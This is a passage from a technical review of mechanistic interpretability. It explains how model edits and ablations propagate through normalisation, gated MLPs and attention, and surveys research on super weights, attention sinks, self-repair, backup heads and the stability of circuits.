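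Diffusion language models show the same problem, and better localisation could not have fixed it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared LLaDA and Dream with two ordinary models of the same size and depth. In all four, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, and edits there worked well when the new answer was one token long. With longer answers, the diffusion models failed far more often. They fill in an answer a few tokens at a time, but the researchers had optimised the edit only for a fully blank answer. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation recovered much of the lost performance without changing the location of the edit. The fault would hardly show up on CounterFact, where about 98 per cent of answers are a single token for LLaDA.

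## How attention, gating and normalisation pass on a change

An edit such as ROME's shifts one layer's output, and every later block then processes the shifted residual stream through normalisation, attention and a gated MLP layer. Each of these can enlarge, shrink or redirect the shift.

Suppose an edit adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream as it enters a block. Let $J$ stand for the matrix of an operation's derivatives, in which each entry is the slope of one output number against one input number, computed at the unedited model's values. To a first approximation, the change leaves the two layers of the block as

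$$\delta' = \delta + J_{\mathrm{Attn}}J_{\mathrm{Norm}}\,\delta, \qquad \delta'' = \delta' + J_{\mathrm{MLP}}J_{\mathrm{Norm}}\,\delta'$$

where each $J_{\mathrm{Norm}}$ belongs to the normalisation just before that layer. The bare $\delta$ is the change itself, which the residual stream carries forward intact. The other terms are the layers' responses to it. Chaining these equations through all the blocks gives the slope of any chosen output $f$, such as a logit, against every entry of $\delta$:

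$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f \cdot \delta$$

This is a first-order estimate, which treats the slopes as constant while the edit changes the activations. It takes little compute because one backward pass, as used in training, gives the slopes for every component at once.

### Normalisation

In a toy residual stream of two numbers, $(3, 4)$, an attention head wrote the 3 and another component wrote the 4. With scale factors of one and no $\epsilon$, RMSNorm divides both by $r = \sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so the next layer reads $(0.85, 1.13)$. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, the stream becomes $(0, 4)$, $r$ falls to 2.83, and the next layer reads $(0, 1.41)$. The second number it reads has risen by 25 per cent, although the 4 in the stream did not change. In general, if removing a contribution changes the divisor from $r$ to $r'$, the normalised value of every coordinate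 that the contribution did not affect changes by a factor of $r/r'$. This rescaling is one source of self-repair after an ablation.

Writing $y_i = x_i/r$ for the normalised numbers, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \frac{y_i y_j}{d}\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same coordinate and 0 otherwise. The last term couples every coordinate to every other. In the example, the slope of the second output against the first input is −0.136. If an edit removes a tenth of the head's contribution, this forecasts a rise of 0.0407, and the true rise is 0.0408. If the edit removes all of it, the forecast is 0.41 and the true rise is 0.28.

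The slopes give a worse estimate when the contribution being removed makes up most of the stream $x$. Normalisation cancels any rescaling of $x$, so the slope along $x$ is zero and the first-order estimate for removing such a contribution is close to zero. But what remains may point in a completely different direction, so the normalised output can change a lot.

### Gates

One unit of a gated MLP layer computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ is the input to the gate and $u$ is the signal that the gate multiplies. Its slopes are

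$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u} = \mathrm{SiLU}(g), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial g} = u\,\sigma(g)\big(1 + g(1-\sigma(g))\big), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Raising $u$ from 1 to 2 changes the output by 1.76 when $g = 2$, but only by −0.07 when $g = -4$. The same edit has about 24 times as much effect on a prompt that opens the gate as on one that closes it. The first-order forecast is exact in both cases because the output is linear in $u$ when $g$ is fixed. But a researcher who measured the slope only on prompts that close the gate would conclude that the unit hardly matters.

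Forecasts are much worse when the edit moves the gate. At $g = -4$ and $u = 1$, the output's slope with respect to $g$ is slightly negative. If an edit raises $g$ to 2, the forecast based on that slope is −0.39, but the true output is 1.76, so the forecast has the wrong sign. An upstream edit usually shifts $g$ and $u$ together, which adds a product of the two shifts that forecasts from the separate slopes leave out.

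### Attention

Raising one of a head's attention weights lowers the others. If $z_r$ is the score for position $r$ before the softmax,

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial z_r} = \alpha_s\big(\mathbb{1}[s=r] - \alpha_r\big)$$

Adding 1 to a position's attention score raises a weight of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a weight of 0.99 only to 0.996. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.25 at a weight of 0.50 and 0.0099 at 0.99, so by this measure a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position looks insensitive to edits. But an edit that lowers that position's score by 5 reduces its weight from 0.99 to 0.40, whereas extrapolating from the slope gives 0.94.

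An edit can change which positions a head attends to, through the queries and keys, or what it copies from them, through the values. With $\bar{v} = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$ for the head's average value, the two effects are

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{head} \approx W_O\sum_s \alpha_s\,\Delta v_s \;+\; W_O\,\alpha_r (v_r - \bar{v})\,\Delta z_r$$

The part for copied values is exact if the attention weights do not change. The part for attention depends on how much the value at position $r$ differs from the average. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions whose values are 10 and 0, so its output is 5. Adding 1 to the first score raises the output to 7.31. If both values were 10, the same change in attention would not affect the output.

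| Change | Before | First-order forecast | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation: remove a tenth of the 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Normalisation: remove all of the 3 | 1.13 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Gate at 2: raise the signal from 1 to 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Signal at 1: raise the gate input from −4 to 2 | −0.07 | −0.39 | 1.76 |
| Attention weight of 0.50: add 1 to the score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
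| Attention weight of 0.99: take 5 from the score | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Interpretability researchers often freeze normalisation, dividing by the unedited model's $r$ even if the edit changes $r$. Direct logit attribution, the usual way to calculate how much a component contributes to a logit, relies on this. In the $(3, 4)$ example, freezing would predict no change in the second number.

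Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error that freezing causes by building models without normalisation. They used a method from *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), extending it from the smallest GPT-2 to all four sizes. They replaced the divisor, which LayerNorm recomputes for every vector, with a fixed average. Replacing every divisor at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and fine-tuned the model between replacements.

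Removing LayerNorm made the models only slightly worse at predicting most text. On a filtered test set, the average loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) was between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than that of the best comparable model with LayerNorm, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. But on the unfiltered version of the same text, the largest edited model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median barely differed, so a very small number of sequences caused the increase. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model was extremely overconfident on sequences that the filter had removed, which contained tokens absent from the fine-tuning data.

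In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution was off by an average of 49 per cent (95 per cent interval 30 to 66) of the true effect of removing an attention head's output from the final residual stream. Without LayerNorm the error was necessarily zero, because only a linear map then separates the last layer from the logits. The 49 per cent is for the logit of the correct token. The final normalisation multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so some of this error concerns the model's confidence more than its choice of token.

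Attribution patching did not improve. This method is a first-order estimate of activation patching:

$$f(x; a \leftarrow a^*) - f(x) \approx \nabla_a f(x)\cdot(a^* - a)$$

where $a$ is the activation on the prompt $x$ and $a^*$ the activation from the other prompt. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, whereas real patching needs a forward pass for each. Baroni and colleagues compared the two on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They patched the residual stream before each block, where the estimate is known to be poor. Interpretability researchers had often blamed normalisation for this, yet the estimate was no more accurate in the model without it. That leaves the curves in attention and in the MLP layers as the likely cause. The comparison covers one old, small model with an ungated MLP, so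 it can't show how much gates add to the error in newer ones.

### Neurons that change confidence

If the logits in the $(3, 4)$ example depend only on the second number, the head that wrote the 3 has no direct effect on any logit, but removing it scales them all up by 25 per cent and makes the model more confident. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work in this way. They are in the last MLP layer, have unusually large output weights, and write almost entirely to directions that have almost no effect in the final conversion to logits. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

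Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the final LayerNorm responding normally and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Llama 2 7B and several other models have similar neurons. Ablating confidence neurons changes how sure the model is much more often than it changes the most likely token. On repeated text, these neurons lower the model's confidence in its prediction that the repetition will continue.

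Baroni and colleagues later ablated the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium. This raised the loss in the original model but left it unchanged in the version without LayerNorm, which is good evidence that the neurons act through normalisation. The version without LayerNorm was also more confident than its accuracy justified. The three neurons probably explain only part of this overconfidence, which Baroni and colleagues judged too large to come from those neurons alone.

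### Single numbers whose removal wrecks a model

A few activations in most large language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found at most four of them among the about 40,000 activations in a layer of Llama 2 7B on short sentences. The largest was over 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. These large activations occur at fixed coordinates of the residual stream (1415 and 2533 in this model), at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

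Setting these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear made the model's perplexity infinite and reduced its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69.0 to 36.8 per cent. Setting them to their average values left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9 per cent. Both edits ablate the same component, so identifying the component alone would not distinguish between them.

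The normalisation formula helps to explain the difference. At the first token, the two largest values average about 2,557 and −1,507 in a vector of 4,096 numbers, so $r$ is about 46. Removing them would probably make every other value that the next layer reads at that position at least ten times larger. Replacing them with their averages changes them by only about five per cent, because they barely depend on the input.

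In some models, researchers can trace these activations back to individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Accuracy fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the edited model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

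Such a weight is easy to find with one prompt. Yu and colleagues look for a layer where an MLP's $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ has one huge input and one huge output, and take the weight that connects them as the candidate. The product of the input and this weight makes up almost all of the massive activation. When they removed the weight but restored the massive activation, they recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight also affects accuracy in other ways.

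Later work on Llama 2 7B fits this account closely. Yu and colleagues list the model's super weight as the one connecting MLP neuron 7890 to coordinate 2533, one of the two coordinates where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) describes a neuron with the same number that also writes to coordinate 2533. Its gate opens for the first token and stays nearly shut for the rest.

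Locating super weights is one of the better examples of using an internal measurement to predict a behavioural collapse, though the choice of measurement matters. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing the published super weights from five models made all five collapse. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose 3,663-fold. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. Because the two methods were tested on different models, it is still unclear whether the second group has super weights.

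Multiple-choice accuracy can fall only moderately even when a model collapses. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a badly damaged model can still rank four given answers fairly well.

Training only the largest of these weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the science questions from 60.7 per cent to about 25, which is chance. Training 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised it to 64.2 per cent. As with facts, knowing that a behaviour depends on a component did not show where to train.

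Size is no better as a guide to which activations matter. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the largest activation channel sends the diffusion model LLaDA into repetitive loops but lowers Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy only slightly. The layer where the largest activations form also varies between models. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found that they jump suddenly in early or middle layers in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but build up gradually in Qwen3.5 and Gemma. An engineer would therefore have to measure each model separately.

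### Attention sinks and gated attention

Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token is the most common sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the head must attend to some token even when it has nothing useful to copy. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes one influential explanation, which is that the sink lets such a head have almost no effect.

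Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how the three operations in a block combine to produce a sink in models of the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention there applies the same linear map in every prompt. This turns the vector towards a particular direction $s$. In an early MLP layer, the gate is open and $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \approx g$, so the output is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input $h$. For the coordinates where massive activations appear, it is roughly

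$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda$. If an edit doubles $s \cdot h$, the output quadruples, while a first-order estimate says that it triples. The residual stream carries the huge values forward until a late layer writes values of opposite sign that cancel them.

In between, normalisation divides by $r$, which is determined mostly by the massive activations. This shrinks the token's other values almost to zero, so later layers receive nearly the same vector in every prompt. Attention heads can then learn to recognise the key computed from that vector. In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

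Massive activations and sinks can also exist separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818 and a measure of how common sinks are was 46.0 per cent. With an extra normalisation on the output of each layer, the largest activation fell to 520 and the sink measure was 44.7 per cent. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink measure to 61.0 per cent. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. Baroni and colleagues found a similar pattern after removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. The first token's vector was no longer unusually long, but the share of heads that gave it at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent.

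*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the current token. The gate can turn off a head's output, so the head doesn't need an attention sink. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that such gates nearly eliminate both sinks and massive activations, with little increase in perplexity. Models whose gates depended only on position or on the token's identity still had strong sinks.

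Ordinary and gated attention should respond differently to edits. If a head in an ordinary model puts 0.99 of its weight on a sink and an edit stops it from attending there, the remaining positions share a total weight of 1 instead of 0.01, so a head that did almost nothing starts copying at full strength. With gated attention, a closed gate would suppress most of that output. But an edit that opened the gate would let through whatever the head was attending to, and the slope measured while the gate was nearly shut would do little to predict that change. These are deductions from the formulas, since the studies compared trained models and did not edit them in this way.

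### How far activations can move before the output changes

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) measured how the whole network responds when the activations after the first layer are moved in small steps from those of one prompt to those of another. The output hardly changed for most of the way, then changed sharply at a boundary. Untrained models did not show this pattern, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and larger models. Crossing one boundary typically flipped the sign of hundreds or thousands of gates. Many small changes inside the network therefore cancel out or have no effect, so counting them would be a poor way to predict how behaviour will change.

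On one of these plateaus, the slope is close to zero, so a first-order estimate predicts almost no effect, however large the change. This is accurate until the activation reaches the edge of the plateau. Changes of the same size in opposite directions can also have effects of different sizes, although a first-order estimate predicts equal and opposite effects. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a sparse-autoencoder feature did much more damage than doubling it.

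The distance to the edge depends on direction. *Interim research report*, a 2024 post on GPT-2, found that moving an activation towards another real activation affected the output more than moving it in a random direction. Its author later lost confidence in this result because much of the difference might come from the choice of baseline.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more careful test on six models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. They rotated the activation $a$ at an early layer towards a direction $d$ by an angle $\theta$, without changing its length:

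$$a(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\,a + \sin(\theta)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. They then recorded the angle at which the stream near the end of the network had moved by a set amount. Keeping the length fixed matters, because otherwise a direction might seem important merely for changing the divisor in the normalisation.

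They compared directions that stand for one concept, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. If the model's response depended only on the size of the change, weighted differently in different directions, the angles would trace an ellipse, which corresponds to an exponent $p = 2$ in their fitted formula. The fitted $p$ was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. This supports the idea that trained models preserve changes along the directions they use and suppress the rest.

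The difference is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone, which is about 5 per cent more at $p = 2.3$. Individual directions differed far more. On one measure of the change in output, the most responsive had about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. An engineer would learn more from testing the direction she plans to use than from knowing that it represents a concept.

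*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) applies the same geometry by adjusting the strength of a steering vector so that the activation crosses from one flat region into another. This made models switch to another language more reliably than a fixed strength did.

### Which edits a first-order estimate can forecast

Researchers can calculate part of the effect of some edits exactly. Changing $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in an MLP layer shifts that layer's output by the weight change times an input that the edit leaves unchanged, which is why ROME's leak formula works. The same holds for $W_O$ and $W_V$ in an attention layer, since neither affects that layer's attention weights. But changes to $W_Q$ or $W_K$ immediately pass through a softmax, and changes to $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ through a SiLU curve. Calculating the effect of even a large edit to the last MLP layer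 requires recomputing only the final normalisation and the logits, so there is no reason to freeze the normalisation divisor there.

When many layers follow, a first-order estimate is reasonable if the edit moves the activations only slightly. Replacing a nearly constant activation with its average does this, and a small weight change or weak steering may too. The formulas don't set a general limit on how small the change must be, but one can test an edit by running the model with a tenth of it and then with half of it. If the effect does not grow about fivefold, the first-order estimate is already misleading.

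Predicting the effect of an edit requires a full forward pass if the edit sets a large contribution to zero, or if it may open or close gates, pull attention away from a sink, disturb the first token in early layers, or push an activation past the edge of a plateau. But a forward pass through the edited model already measures its behaviour, for one input and one token. In these cases, knowledge of the internals can help choose which inputs to try, such as prompts on which the relevant gates are open, but the forecast comes from running the edited model.

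## Switching off an attention head

Setting an attention head's output to zero is a large edit, and first-order estimates are inaccurate for such edits. Researchers have studied this edit most closely in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the heads that produce this answer. They call the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time.

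Their circuit contains 26 heads, which together output the name that appears only once in the sentence. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry this to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by calculating what each name-mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two negative name-movers attend to the same names but lower their logits.

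Ablating all three name-movers reduced the lead for "Mary" by only 5 per cent. It should have removed most of the lead, since these heads write the answer. Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the ablated model and found eight more heads, the backup name-movers, that now wrote the right name to the output. Four of them closely resemble name-movers even in the intact model. The other four look different; two of them, for example, attend equally to both names and copy both.

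### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Let $\ell$ be a logit, or the lead of one logit over another. Suppose a head writes the vector $a$ on some prompt, an ablation replaces it with $\tilde a$, and $w$ is the vector that converts the normalised residual stream into $\ell$. Then

$$D = \frac{w\cdot a}{r}, \qquad \Delta D = \frac{w\cdot(\tilde a - a)}{r}, \qquad T = \ell(\tilde a) - \ell(a), \qquad R = T - \Delta D$$

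The head's direct effect $D$ counts only what the head itself adds to the output, and $\Delta D$ is how much the ablation changes $D$. Both use the final normalisation divisor $r$ from the intact model. The total effect $T$ comes from running the ablated model and letting every later component respond. The self-repair $R$ is the difference between $T$ and $\Delta D$.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. If the replacement adds nothing, the change in direct effect, $\Delta D$, is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

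Self-repair can occur without any backup. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP layer that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and $R$ is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

### From whole layers to single heads

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn on 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, the set of facts used to test ROME. They used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than its direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When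 they ablated the attention in layer 18, for instance, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was removed. Both responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The amount restored was also fairly predictable there. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Direct effect was not predictive for early layers, because ablating them did a lot of damage although they had almost no direct effect.

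Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require it. Dropout may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads instead of layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They resample-ablated heads one at a time in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, on up to a million tokens each, and averaged the results over the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was much less regular than in the Chinchilla model. The repair for a single head could be almost zero on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.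 One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect with no clear relation to the effect of ablating it.

A few neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, one neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect on over 40 per cent of the tokens examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. Of the tokens with the most repair after a head ablation in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent. An engineer would therefore find it hard to list the neurons in advance.

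### What normalisation contributes

Part of self-repair comes from normalisation. As in the $(3, 4)$ example, the final divisor usually falls after an ablation, here from $r$ to $r'$, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$T = \left(\frac{r}{r'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{r}{r'}\,\Delta D$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $r/r'$ is 1.02. Then $T$ = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a ratio 2 per cent above one offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. At a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda found tokens where zeroing a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M raised the correct logit.

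They measured the ratio for another head of that model, chosen because it shows the effect well, on the 2 per cent of a million tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above one on 90.66 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. A ratio above one multiplies every logit's distance from the average logit by the same factor. The correct token regains some of its logit, but the gaps between its rivals also grow. The model becomes slightly more confident in whichever tokens the remaining components promote, without recovering the information that the head supplied.

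In many layers, rescaling made up for an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across tokens. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap the percentages to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

### Finding backups by ablating the name-movers first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, explain why backups are hard to find in an intact model. In a simplified version of their argument, the main heads supply $q = 1$, which falls to 0 when someone ablates them. A backup has activation $b = 1$, and the logit is

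$$\ell = \ell_0 + q + (1-q)\,b$$

where $\ell_0$ is the rest of the logit. While $q = 1$, ablating the backup changes nothing and the slope with respect to $b$ is zero, just as for a head that plays no part in the task. After the main heads are gone, the backup supplies the whole missing amount. No score based on measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can tell such a backup from an irrelevant head.

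Their method therefore ablates every candidate head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads $S$ already ablated, and scores the growth in its effect:

$$G_u = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z - z_{\{u\}}), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, and its subscript shows which heads are ablated. The intact model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. $\mathcal{E}$ is large when the ablation changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another.

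Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name-movers as $S$ and the other 141 heads as candidates. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Growth scored 0.941, compared with 0.758 for the effect in the ablated model alone, 0.665 for the best gradient-based score from the intact model, and 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model.

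To test whether these eight heads respond to any serious damage, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, in damage to the lead and in overall change to the output. When they ablated those sets instead, the AUC was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. All the documented backups are in the last three layers, but ranking only the heads in those layers still gave an AUC of 0.909. The growth score also worked with mean and resample ablation, with AUCs of 0.974 and 0.961.

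To test whether the heads the method found carry the repair, the researchers ablated the name-movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.90 logits. Holding the eight documented backups instead lowered it by a further 0.57, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though that last figure varied widely. The method therefore finds heads that matter, but only four of its top eight are documented backups, which is less impressive than its AUC of 0.941 suggests.

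Real backup heads are also easier to find than perfectly dormant ones would be. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence, without ablating any, identified the backups with an AUC of 0.96, but this works only for someone who already knows how name-mover heads behave.

Gong and colleagues also split the lead for "Mary" into direct effects, both before and after zeroing the name-movers. The last contribution below is calculated by subtraction.

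| Contribution to the lead | Intact | Name-movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Lead | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Without self-repair, the lead would have been about 0.05, and the model would have chosen between the names almost at random. The backups supply only about half of the recovery, and the other heads supply slightly more. Some of the other heads' contribution is probably anti-erasure. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct effect, a negative name-mover repeatedly appeared in the top eight.

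### Rescaling does not create the backups

If rescaling causes part of self-repair, these "backups" might be ordinary heads whose output the normalisation has enlarged. Gong and colleagues tested this by repeating the ablations with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from roughly zero to below zero. Rescaling had been adding to the measured growth of heads in general, which made the real backups harder to pick out.

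This is consistent with what Rushing and Nanda found, because the two studies measured different quantities. Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, and 2 per cent of a logit of 15 is 0.3. Gong and colleagues measured the lead of one name over another, and 2 per cent of 2.57 is 0.05. Rescaling would have to multiply the unrepaired lead of 0.05 more than fortyfold to reach 2.29. So normalisation can hide the loss of a modest direct effect, but it cannot replace the information that separated the two names once the heads that supplied it are gone, and other heads have to supply it instead.

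### Repair as a side effect of ablation

An ablated model may contain activations that no input could produce and that it never encountered in training. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had learned self-repair. After finding that normalisation contributed to it, they warned that many other cases might also be by-products of pushing the model into unfamiliar states. They suggest either freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most.

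The value that replaces a head's output determines what information an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This keeps information about where a name belongs but removes information about which name occurs twice.

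Several findings suggest that the backup name-movers are more than an artefact. Rushing and Nanda report that on general text, with nothing ablated, these heads sometimes do the same copying as name-movers. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' output grew under every replacement method they tried, even when they only partly reduced the name-movers' output. Reductions of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent made the backups' output grow by 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent respectively. Such a steady rise would be unlikely if the backups responded only when the model was in a highly abnormal state.

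The reason models have backups is less clear. McGrath and colleagues point out that self-repair protects against damage that never occurs in normal use, which seems like a waste of parameters. Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation they call iterative inference, in which each layer improves a running guess at the next token. If an early head has not yet copied the name, the signal that a name is needed is still there, and a later head that can copy the name does so. They admit that this explanation fits some heads badly, such as those that attend to the previous token, which do not seem to get repaired.

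Models trained without any damage can also tolerate it. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences and then corrupted part of the input. The models often still continued the sequence correctly, and disabling up to all eight heads in any one layer made little difference on average. Recovering from a corrupted input is a different problem from recovering after an ablation, so this is only an analogy.

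Whether repair is an artefact matters more for understanding what a head does in the intact model than for predicting the effects of ablating it. If an engineer releases a model with a head set to zero, users get the rescaled logits regardless of what caused the rescaling.

### Circuits that change with the data

Anyone who forecasts from a circuit also assumes that another researcher with similar data would find the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for automated searches, which score every connection between components and keep the important ones. They first calculated exact scores for each prompt in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a typical connection's score was about half its mean. With the fast gradient approximation that many searches use, the standard deviation was often larger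 than the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then ran the searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, on the indirect-object task and two others. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten connections with seven in common score 7/13, or 0.54. The average over all models and tasks was 0.56, compared with about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively propose 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

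Changing the search settings could matter even more. On a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, two searches of the instruction-tuned Llama produced circuits with an overlap of 0.086. The searches differed in how they averaged scores and replaced activations. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so agreement with the model's behaviour could not show which one to trust. An engineer would ablate almost entirely different connections depending on which circuit they used.

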